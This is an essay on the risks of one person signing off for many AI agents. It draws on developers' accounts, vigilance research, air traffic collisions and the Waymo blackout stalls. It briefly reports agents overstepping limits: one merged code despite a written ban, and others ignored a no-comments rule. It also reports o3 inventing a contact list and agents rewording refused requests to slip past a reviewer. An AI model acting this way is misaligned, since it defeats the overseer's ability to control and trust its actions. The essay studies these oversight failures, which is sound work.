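# One person signing off for many AI agents: how a single human custodian fails

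## What a single custodian does and how one can fail

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money, as well as producing text. Some people and companies now run several agents at once, with one agent's output becoming the next one's input. Such a group is a multi-model system, even if all its agents run on the same AI model. The custodian is the one person who can stop the group and whose approval it needs. That approval is called the sign-off, and an action may not go ahead without it.

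Large organisations have so far connected few of their agents. In the first quarter of 2026, 9% of businesses said they were orchestrating multiple agents across their workflows, according to a KPMG figure reported by Fortune (2026). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, also reports that deliberate coordination between agents was rare in the companies consulted. Software development was the main exception. Most detailed accounts of one person in charge of many agents come from founders and developers who work alone.

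### One request, from agent to sign-off

*Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes building Whelk, software with apps for phones, computers and the terminal, with Grazier as the only person on the project. His agents write the code, open each proposed change, run the tests and answer the reviews. A panel of other agents reads every change and posts its findings. In the first 108 days the project took in 2,364 commits (saved sets of edits), of which 1,551 listed an AI model as co-author.

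Work on a task starts when Grazier puts it in the ready queue. Agents can file ideas in a backlog but cannot promote them. An agent writes the change and runs the checks. If it needs a decision, it attaches one concrete question to the task, which moves to Grazier's own queue. The agent may not write the answer. Reviewer agents can report problems, but their verdict is advisory, and they cannot rule that a problem is acceptable. Grazier then reads the change and decides. Only an approver can request a merge, the step that makes a change part of the main code. After the merge, Grazier tests whatever needs human eyes or his own devices, and only he can mark the task as done.

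The ban on merging was at first only a written instruction to the agents, and on 24 September 2026 an agent merged a change anyway. Four days later Grazier enforced the ban through server permissions. The server now rejects any merge request from an agent, and none has merged since. A second rule, against writing comments in the code, remained only an instruction, and about 1,200 new comments appeared in seven weeks.

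Gölles (2026), in *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge*, describes agents that prepare his meetings, draft quotes for customers and write content. When he tells his phone to have a quote prepared, the agent treats the message as an order and returns a preview. The preview carries a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes whenever the contents do. His explicit yes creates an approval file with the same code, and the program that guards the company's records writes the quote only if the two codes match, so the recorded quote is the one he reviewed. The preview works as a permission prompt, an agent's request for approval of one specific action. If an agent has a question and Gölles does not answer within ten minutes, its session saves its place and waits. The arrangement is therefore fail-closed, meaning that actions stop when the custodian does not answer, whereas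 in a fail-open arrangement they go ahead.

Engineers call a component a single point of failure when its breakdown brings down the whole system because no other component does the same job. Both men have earlier checks, such as tests, reviewer agents and limits on what each agent can touch, but no second person checks the work after them. If Grazier stops approving, work stops and he loses time. If he keeps approving without reading, whatever the earlier checks missed goes straight into the product, while from outside he appears to be having a productive day.

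### The case for one person

People accept this weakness for good reasons, the most obvious being speed. A lone custodian does not have to find a colleague, explain the change and wait. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) reports that in two weeks of autumn 2026 the agents of Cindori, a one-person maker of Mac apps, added more commits to its app Backdrop than it had received in the previous five years. Sensei, another Cindori app, merged 662 pull requests (proposed changes) in five days. Grazier expects a change opened in the morning to merge the same day.

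A second reviewer's salary would also cancel much of what a sole founder saves by using agents. Nolan (2026) gives the example of Maor Shlomo, who spent seven years building a company of over 100 people, then built Base44, a tool for making software by chatting, in four months without any of those employees. Wix bought it for $80 million in June 2025. One celebrated success is weak evidence of how the average solo founder fares, but it explains the appeal of working this way.

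The argument from responsibility seems to me the strongest of the three.

Lawyers speak of a "many hands" problem when responsibility is divided among so many people that nobody is clearly responsible, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find this problem in how companies develop and deploy agents. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable, answerable party for every agent, and a sole custodian fully meets that demand. But the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that if machines cannot be accountable, people have to be able to understand what the machines produce. He expects instead that machines will review other machines' fixes overnight and humans will rubber-stamp them in the morning.

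In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani argues that the amount of review a change needs depends on how much damage it could do, which he calls its "blast radius". He concedes that much of the alarm does not apply to one person shipping something that a handful of people will run. That is a fair defence of many solo projects, but a weaker one for Whelk, which Grazier expects people to trust with their private data.

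### What oversight needs, and what each failure removes

A person can answer for a result without having had any real chance to prevent a bad one. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, use an established term for people in that position: "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. They list four things that an overseer needs:

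- knowledge of what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail;
- observation of its actions and intermediate steps, in a form the person can interpret;
- control over its behaviour, for example through limits on tools and data;
- timely intervention, which means pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

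Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows the difference. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's figures fell within the permitted error. The team found only by reviewing its steps that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. A custodian who had only the final figures and an approve button would have approved the result.

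A custodian can lose these four things in at least six ways.

| Failure | What happens | What the custodian loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Scrutiny declines as hours or requests accumulate | Observation: the request is on the screen, but the person no longer takes it in |
| Overload | Requests or events arrive faster than the custodian can judge them | Timely intervention, then observation as the time per request shrinks |
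| Deference | The custodian follows the machines' output, especially when several agree | Knowledge: an independent view of the task |
| Persuasion or pressure | Argument changes the custodian's mind, or insistence wears down resistance | Knowledge under persuasion, control under pressure |
| Capture | The custodian serves the agents' aims, a private stake or an outsider instead of the duty to check | Intervention, although the means for it remain |
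| Absence | The custodian is asleep, away or unreachable | Observation and intervention; only limits set in advance still work |

Capture fits the scheme badly. Passi and Singh describe what people need to oversee well, and a captured custodian may have all of it but no longer wants to use it, so better dashboards would not help. Pressure is also an awkward case, since someone who gives in to it may know that the answer should have been no.

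### Long watches, trust and lost practice

Psychologists have studied fatigue of this kind since the Second World War. In 1943 the British Air Force had Norman Mackworth find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his test. Observers watched a line move in regular steps around a plain white background, like the hand of a clock, and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. This decline in detecting rare events the longer people watch is called the vigilance decrement.

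Mackworth also tried remedies for the decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling a tired custodian to be careful is therefore a poor safeguard.

Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. An observer may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal. Or the observer may still see the difference but demand more evidence before reporting a signal, which psychologists call a stricter criterion. In separate experiments published in 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A third possibility is that people stop paying attention for stretches of the watch. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in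 vigilance research*, describe the decrement as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but say its cause is still an open problem.

In one experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate review, people looked for a slightly enlarged disc in a row of six, and researchers varied the share of rows containing one from 2% to 36%. Correct reports and false alarms both rose as enlarged discs became more common. If custodians behave the same way, one whose agents are nearly always right will become reluctant to object. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing known-bad outputs into those awaiting approval to measure how many the reviewer catches. This might also help the reviewer by making bad outputs less rare and providing the feedback that worked for Mackworth's observers.

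His half-hour does not apply directly to someone approving requests, because the clock watcher stares at a display on which almost nothing happens, while an approver must answer each permission prompt. Approval fatigue, the decline of a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate, is a closer concept. The Claude Code study discussed later measured approval rates.

Deference comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because no alarm went off. Even a rested custodian with plenty of time can fall into it. According to Reid and colleagues, reviewers who over-trust the output stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, so they can no longer notice when the output is wrong.

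Good automation can make this worse. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes this argument about industrial plants and other systems that people supervise. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something unusual goes wrong. But skill fades without use, and people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Better automation therefore gives the operator less practice and leaves them with harder cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, and she suggested regular manual control or practice on simulators.

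Passi and Singh similarly argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. A founder who reads code closely every day keeps one relevant skill in practice, more so than a plant operator watching dials. It is less clear whether reading alone preserves the judgement that came from years of writing code. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people, partly to keep that judgement in use.

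### How small miss rates add up

The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer refuses. Call it *c*, and suppose that *k* dangerous requests reach the custodian. The chance of catching all of them is *c* multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − *c*^*k*

A custodian who catches 90% of dangerous requests has about a 65% chance of missing at least one out of ten (1 − 0.9^10). Raising the catch rate to 99% lowers this chance to just under 10%, but over a hundred dangerous requests it rises to 63%. To keep it below 5% over ten, the custodian would need to catch about 99.5% of dangerous requests.

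Only dangerous requests count towards *k*, but a higher total volume makes them arrive sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a thousand is dangerous. The tenth dangerous request then arrives after about 500 days at 20 requests a day, and after about 77 days at 130 a day, which is roughly the rate at which Groth's Sensei merged changes.

The formula assumes that the custodian has the same chance of catching each dangerous request, regardless of what happened with the others. Real custodians break that assumption in several ways. A custodian who tires, catching 90% of the first five dangerous requests and 70% of the next five, has a 90% chance of letting at least one through. Another custodian might have a blind spot, completely missing one in ten kinds of danger, but always catch the rest. If this custodian meets ten requests of a single kind, the chance that at least one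 passes is only 10%, but if one passes, all ten do. An agent that rewords a refused request and tries again adds to *k* each time, and may eventually find a wording that gets approved.

A custodian can also easily get a high catch rate by refusing every request, but then the agents are useless. The catch rate means little without the number of harmless requests the custodian refused. The damage from approving a harmful request also depends on whether anyone can undo it.

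### What several agents add

Supervising one agent already involves most of these problems. The first problem a group adds is the volume of work to review. A person reading all 662 of Sensei's pull requests over five eight-hour days would have had about three and a half minutes for each. Groth has a fresh agent review the work before it merges, which reduces his load but makes the result depend more on machine review.

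Reid and colleagues use "oversight saturation" to describe the general condition in which agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, with the activity compounding as the number of agents grows. It can lead to over-trust, decision fatigue, disengagement and loss of skill, and may persist for a long time before a failure exposes it. They propose a maximum review load for each reviewer, above which the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Adding reviewers would mean that the system no longer had a single custodian.

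Solo developers have arrived at similar limits. Déramond (2026), in *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents*, caps the number of items that may wait for him in each repository and takes the agents' questions one at a time. Grazier limits each change to 1,500 hand-written lines and lets the whole project move only as fast as he can read carefully. He also forbids agents to suggest that he check less, whether by sampling or by sorting work into tiers. Reid and colleagues do recommend tiers, with automated rules handling low-risk, reversible actions. Their approach saves attention for the cases that deserve it, but a dangerous action mislabeled as low-risk never reaches the custodian. Grazier's approach avoids that error, though it is slower. His account shows that one founder can work under a strict limit, but he gives no catch rate, so it is unclear how much he catches under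 it.

Speed is a separate problem from volume. An error can pass through a chain of agents before a person has read the first message, so even a custodian with a short queue may step in too late. Only limits that apply before an action, such as Grazier's server permission, work as fast as the agents do.

A custodian who sees five approvals from five reviewer agents may have far fewer than five independent opinions. One reason is correlated error, the tendency of two checkers, human or machine, to miss the same things. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models also tend to shift towards whatever the other agents in a discussion appear to believe.

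Actions that each look harmless can also cause harm together. Reid and colleagues retell a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, was asked to look up the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The only harm was wasted time. A sensible custodian would approve requests to create an empty file, open a folder or search a mailbox (*k* in the formula was zero), and approving them one by one would not have exposed the mistake.

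To catch an error like this, the custodian has to follow what the agents send each other. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents. The question was which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce a one-line answer. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read.

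## One controller for two jobs: the 2025 Washington air collision

Air traffic controllers also must track several independent actors at once, and investigators have studied their failures for decades. Pilots fly their own aircraft, but around a busy airport they need a controller's clearance to land, take off or pass through, and that clearance works much like a sign-off.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and flight 5342, a regional jet arriving from Wichita, collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. One controller was responsible for both aircraft. The fullest account is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

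### How two jobs became one

The tower has a local control position for planes landing and taking off, and a helicopter control position for helicopters crossing the same airspace. A supervisor may assign both to one person. On the day of the accident, one person had been doing both jobs since 15:40, more than five hours before the collision. The tower staffed the positions separately for only about 80 minutes that day. The supervisor on duty that evening said a different supervisor had decided to combine them. Investigators could not establish why, because the tower's rules no longer required anyone to log the reason.

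Those rules had softened over the years, as Soper (2026) traces in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board. In 2016 the wording was that the helicopter position "must be open". By 2023 it was "must normally be decombined", and in 2024 "must" became "should". The collision happened at 20:48 on a Wednesday, within the weekday hours of 10:00 to 21:30 when the 2024 rule applied. But the supervisor had discretion, and he described the combined arrangement as "standard".

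Controllers had a reasonable case for combining the positions. One told the NTSB that he preferred to do so when there were few helicopters, because it saved coordinating with a colleague and helped him "build a bigger picture" of the traffic. People defend a single custodian on similar grounds, but the controller was describing light traffic.

### The last twenty minutes

The controller took over the combined position at 19:28. The number of aircraft on his frequencies rose, fell and rose again:

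| Time before the collision | Aircraft | Of which helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

At 20:43 he asked flight 5342 to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, to leave more room for departures on runway 1. The new approach took the jet across the helicopter's route along the river.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to runway 33. It was then 6.5 nautical miles away. The crew did not hear the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, an arrangement in which pilots take responsibility for avoiding an aircraft they can see. The controller approved. Five planes were approaching from the south in the dark, and the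 NTSB believes the instructor had probably picked out the wrong one.

The controller meant to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter too, but he turned first to a departing plane, a landing plane and calls from two more helicopters. He never got back to the jet. Helicopters and planes used separate frequencies, so the two crews could hear him but not each other, which made him the main link between them.

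The tower's conflict alert, which warns of a possible collision with a sound and a flashing label on the radar display, went off 26 seconds before impact. Six seconds later the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. During this instruction, one of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of it. The instructor again said he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller agreed. The controller was talking to another arriving flight when the aircraft collided.

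He had not issued a safety alert. Federal rules put this alert ahead of other duties once a controller sees that two aircraft are dangerously close. The alert should give each crew the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an immediate turn, climb or descent. The NTSB found that with a standard alert, either crew could have acted to avert the collision.

The conflict alert was easy to discount because it looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was, and controllers said it often went off for aircraft in no danger of colliding. It activated five times in the last 18 minutes before the collision. In a second presentation to the board, Wilson (2026) lists desensitisation as a concern. A permission prompt has the same defect if it looks the same for deleting a draft as for deleting a customer database.

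### What the NTSB concluded

The statement of probable cause starts with the design of the airspace and reaches the tower third:

1. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. It failed to review its routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving, without considering the limits of what pilots can see and avoid.
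2. The helicopter crew did not maintain effective visual separation.
3. The tower team lost situation awareness, and its performance degraded, because of the high workload of the combined positions. There was also no risk assessment process to identify and mitigate risks in real time. As a result the team misprioritised its duties, gave inadequate traffic advisories and issued no safety alerts to either crew.
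4. The Army failed to ensure that its pilots knew how far their altimeters could be off, and the crew flew above the route's maximum altitude.

After a near-collision in the same place in 2013, a working group of tower staff proposed removing or relocating the route, but according to Soper, the FAA chose not to. Even a fresh controller with one job would have had to work with a layout that kept producing conflicts and left pilots to resolve them by eye.

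A former manager told the NTSB that the tower relied on visual separation by pilots "99% of the time". One Army instructor admitted that he had sometimes asked for visual separation before he could see the other aircraft, because he might otherwise have to wait. The controller had little means of checking the pilot's report on which his approval depended. A custodian is in a similar position when an agent reports that its own tests have passed.

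The NTSB concluded that the tower had enough people that night to staff the two positions separately, and that the supervisor should have done so given the traffic. The full analysis is in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by the board's chairwoman, Homendy. The tower was below its target staffing level overall, but staffing that night was adequate and met FAA directives. Three qualified controllers and one in training were on break. A separate helicopter controller would have taken the five helicopters and left seven planes for the local controller. The board said only that the helicopter crew "might have received" a more timely and effective warning if the positions had been separate.

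### Why overload is hard to notice from inside

The engineer Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A controller needs all three for every aircraft, and each additional aircraft leaves less attention for the rest.

Homendy describes how the controller's attention narrowed. Radio calls draw a controller's attention to whoever is calling. In the last two minutes, 29 transmissions involved six of the 12 aircraft, and he still had to keep track of the other six. The aircraft he spoke to were mostly south and west-southwest of the airport, but the collision happened to the southeast. He also expected the helicopter to keep clear, because visual separation had worked so many times before. When he did see the conflict, he asked a question, which takes less thought than composing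 an alert with a position, a distance and a manoeuvre. A busy custodian who asks an agent "are you sure?" instead of reading the change is taking the same shortcut.

Judging one's own workload also takes attention, which is probably why overloaded people do it badly. The controller said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident. He thought about asking for the positions to be split, but then a helicopter left and he didn't. He said two more helicopters would have made him ask. The total number of aircraft later rose past its earlier peak, mostly because of planes, but he told investigators he believed his workload was decreasing around the time of the accident. The tower's procedures and training documents did not explain when or how to ask for relief.

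Asking would also have taken time he no longer had. He spent 60% of the last two minutes speaking or listening on the radio, and a colleague taking over the helicopters would have needed a briefing. Someone has to split the job before traffic peaks, and it should be someone who isn't handling the traffic.

The supervisor at Reagan National was responsible for this, and he missed the need for it. He had been working for over four hours, the last two or more as supervisor. The controllers' union agreement says employees should not have to work more than two hours without a break, but it did not cover supervisors. He rated the traffic's complexity 2 out of 5, while the controller rated it 3 or 4. He recalled there being one helicopter at a time. The NTSB concluded that his long time on position and complacency had probably reduced his alertness, and that a risk-assessment tool would likely have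 helped him. An assistant controller was monitoring the same traffic but was also writing down what the helicopters were doing, so having a second person there was not enough.

Another remedy is to send the controller less traffic. In 2023 the regional approach control centre asked to lower the airport's maximum arrival rate from 36 to 32 an hour in conditions like those on the night of the accident. A tower manager told the NTSB that district management had called the request "too political". After the collision the FAA reduced the rate to 30.

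### Überlingen and LaGuardia

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller in Zurich was working alone while his colleague rested, which his employer had long tolerated on quiet nights. He was also guiding a late arrival from a second workstation, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and his telephone connections. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and repeatedly tried to phone him but couldn't get through.

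Both planes carried collision-avoidance systems that coordinate with each other, so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. Less than a minute before the collision, the controller noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their own system issued an order to climb, and the other plane's system issued an order to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both planes descended. The controller could not see the systems' orders on his screen.

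The controller's instruction would have been sensible if the machines had not already been coordinating a different response. A custodian who redirects one agent in a group could cause the same kind of conflict if another agent continues with their shared plan. It would be safer to pause the whole group first, or to decide in advance whose instruction takes priority. Aviation chose the second option, and pilots now follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller contradicts it.

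On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia airport hit a fire engine on the runway, killing both pilots. One controller was working both the ground and local frequencies because of another emergency, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*. He told the fire engine several times to stop. PBS reports that one of the engine's crew realised the order was for them only when he heard "Truck 1", and by then they were on the runway. The airport's warning system gave no alert because the rescue vehicles lacked the transponders it needed to track them reliably.

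LaGuardia had a stricter rule than Washington. After a collision there in 1997, when one controller was covering every position, the tower barred combining the local and ground positions before midnight. The 2026 crash happened at 23:37. Claims Journal's *LaGuardia Controller Staffing May Have Violated Procedures Night of Collision, Document Shows* (2026) reports that the rule was still current and that delays had brought 70 flights since 22:00, against an average of 53. If the preliminary account is right, the tower broke its own rule on an unusually busy night. In August, ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said two controllers had gone home early that night.

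The Washington investigation took a year, and the NTSB does not appear to have gone beyond its preliminary report on Flight 8646. Its *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), a page updated on 23 April, gives no probable cause and includes a warning that its information may change.

### How far the comparison goes

Pilots are trained and can refuse or query an instruction. When the controller offered flight 5342 the other runway, the captain could have refused, and he told his first officer "I really don't want to" before deciding to accept. Air Force helicopter crews near the airport sometimes chose to wait without being told to. Some AI agents also stop and ask, but a custodian has less reason to rely on it.

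Air traffic also moves at a speed people can follow. The Washington controller had about two minutes between his first warning to the helicopter and the collision, and 26 seconds between the alert and the collision. A group of agents can take many actions in that time, so a custodian may become overloaded with less notice.

The custodian does have an advantage over a controller, because most agents can stop and wait. A controller can hold helicopters back, as Reagan National's often did, but planes on approach cannot stop in the air. In a fail-closed system, a surge of agent requests need only cause a delay, as long as the custodian keeps reading them. This helps a solo founder, who has no colleague on break to call in.

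## Robotaxis asking for help at once: the 2025 San Francisco blackout

A machine that stops to wait for an answer is safe only if it stops somewhere harmless. On the evening of 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at San Francisco junctions and waited for remote staff to confirm that they could go. Some blocked traffic, including buses and an ambulance.

### What happened on 20 December

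A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the reply. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the outage, explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and was only now adapting them to its current scale.

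Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that it had no notable trouble between noon, when the first signals failed, and about 17:00. Then the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 17:55 and stepped up efforts to park its cars or call them back to depots.

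The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, is almost certainly a count of stops, not cars. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, but only 829 of its cars drove there between noon and 23:00, so some must have stopped more than once. The total also includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in heavy traffic. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, which leaves at most 63 cases where people had to retrieve it, though SFCTA gives 63 as a minimum.

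A few badly placed cars caused much of the harm. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on the city's emergency records, a stalled Waymo stopped an ambulance that dispatchers had sent at 17:14. City staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline at 17:28, and again at 17:55 to ask when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another stalled car delayed a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

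The hotline could not keep up either. Between about 15:00 and 20:00, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. Anyone supervising a group of agents should therefore keep the emergency stop separate from the queue of routine questions.

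Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, and reports to the city peaked after the suspension, between 18:00 and 20:00. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's incident response manager told the hearing the company had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. Half-finished tasks may also cause problems when a custodian halts a group of AI agents.

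Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who thought the cars' software had not failed and blamed an "operational management failure". The distinction is subtle because the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, but the design relied on somebody usually answering promptly.

### How many machines one person can serve

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) disclosed that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. Assistants do not watch the cars continuously, which makes the ratio less alarming. They answer a specific question, usually within seconds, and return to a shared pool. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey adds that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before an assistant replies.

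Whether 43 cars are too many for one person depends mainly on how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven self-driving companies including Waymo, found that none of them would disclose how often this happens.

Robotics researchers have a standard way of estimating the limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. If NT is the neglect time and IT the interaction time, each robot takes up IT out of every NT + IT minutes of the person's time. Fan-out is the number of such robots that one person can run:

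fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

A machine that runs for 59 minutes and 20 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of help has a fan-out of 90. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that designers can raise this number by making robots that need help less often or by shortening each exchange. They also distinguish the time a robot can keep acting from the time a person would be willing to neglect it. This distinction applies to AI agents too, since a coding agent's ability to run for an hour without asking anything does not prove that it should be left alone for that long.

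The formula assumes that each machine needs help just as the person finishes with the one before. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) calls these ideal conditions, in which the operator goes from robot to robot in sequence and there are no false alarms. The formula also treats the machines as independent. If two robots have to push a box together, one may need help because of what the other has just done, and the operator has to switch rapidly between them. Agents that work on each other's output have the same problem.

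Fan-out is therefore an upper limit. A simple queue shows how bad the delays can get before anyone reaches it.

### A queue with invented figures

Suppose one person takes 40 seconds on average to handle a request, and so can answer 90 an hour. These figures and the request rates below are invented, though the lowest rate, 43 an hour, is equivalent to 43 cars each asking once an hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of the person's time needed | Average time to an answer |
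|---|---|---|
| 43 | 48% | 77 seconds |
| 86 | 96% | 15 minutes |
| 129 | 143% | No stable average; the backlog grows by 39 an hour |

The times come from a standard result in queueing theory. If requests arrive at an average rate of λ (lambda) an hour and the person can answer μ (mu) an hour, the average time from request to answer is

1 / (μ − λ)

At 43 requests an hour, the wait is 1/47 of an hour, or 77 seconds, including the 40 seconds of actual work. At 86 requests an hour, it is 15 minutes. Doubling the requests makes the wait almost twelve times as long, even though the person can still, in principle, keep up. Fan-out would allow this person 90 machines that each ask once an hour, but at that load the waiting-time formula gives no finite wait.

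The result assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate below μ. The time needed to answer them is also assumed to vary randomly, with many short answers and a few long ones. One person must take requests in order of arrival, and nobody can give up waiting. The queue must also have been running long enough to settle, which would take many hours at 86 requests an hour.

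The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of requests, so it overestimates the backlog for cars. A car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. If each of 43 cars asked for help after every 20 minutes of driving, the backlog would grow only until about 13 were standing still, because the other 30 would then send the 90 requests an hour that the person can answer. This limit doesn't apply to agents that move on to other tasks while they wait and send requests about those too.

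During a blackout, requests are no longer independent, because a single cause makes many cars ask for help at once. Suppose the 43 cars still make only one request each in the hour, but all at the same moment. The average time to an answer rises from 77 seconds to 14 minutes and 40 seconds, and the last car waits almost 29 minutes. The person is still idle for more than half the hour, so a manager who looked only at average load might conclude that this person could take on more cars.

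San Francisco's outage probably both increased the number of requests and bunched them together. The traffic jams may then have made the delays worse. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo has not published enough information to settle this.

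Software agents can also need help all at once. If a password expires or a test server goes down, every agent that depends on it may turn to the custodian within the same few minutes. The custodian's only reserve for such moments is spare time, which it is tempting to fill. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) already described a trend towards giving people more robots to manage in the time that greater autonomy had freed.

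### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. A similar alert could have helped the Washington controller, who misjudged his own workload. Waymo can also mark a region as being without power. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company told the hearing that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals.

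One human decision about the region replaces many separate confirmations. This is sensible when the requests are all the same, and a lone custodian could do likewise by having agents group questions that share a cause. But it also removes a check on each crossing when the streets are unusually disorderly. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can mostly manage, though Waymo has not said how many of them an assistant confirmed.

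The remedy also works only for causes that somebody has foreseen. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, several cars could not get through streets flooded by a storm, and the company again paused its service in the city (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). These incidents may not have involved a backlog of requests, but in both a single event stopped several cars at once.

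In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that its cars ask for help less often per mile as the software improves, so staffing does not have to grow in step with mileage. That is reasonable for ordinary days. But the fleet has grown to about 4,000 cars, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. A lower average rate of requests is of little use in predicting how many of those cars will ask at once when something unexpected happens.

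### Developers with several coding agents

An assistant who serves 43 cars has a narrow job, and people who supervise coding agents manage far fewer agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three. The most each developer had run at once was generally between three and eight, although one described handing small, isolated tasks to 20 agents in the cloud.

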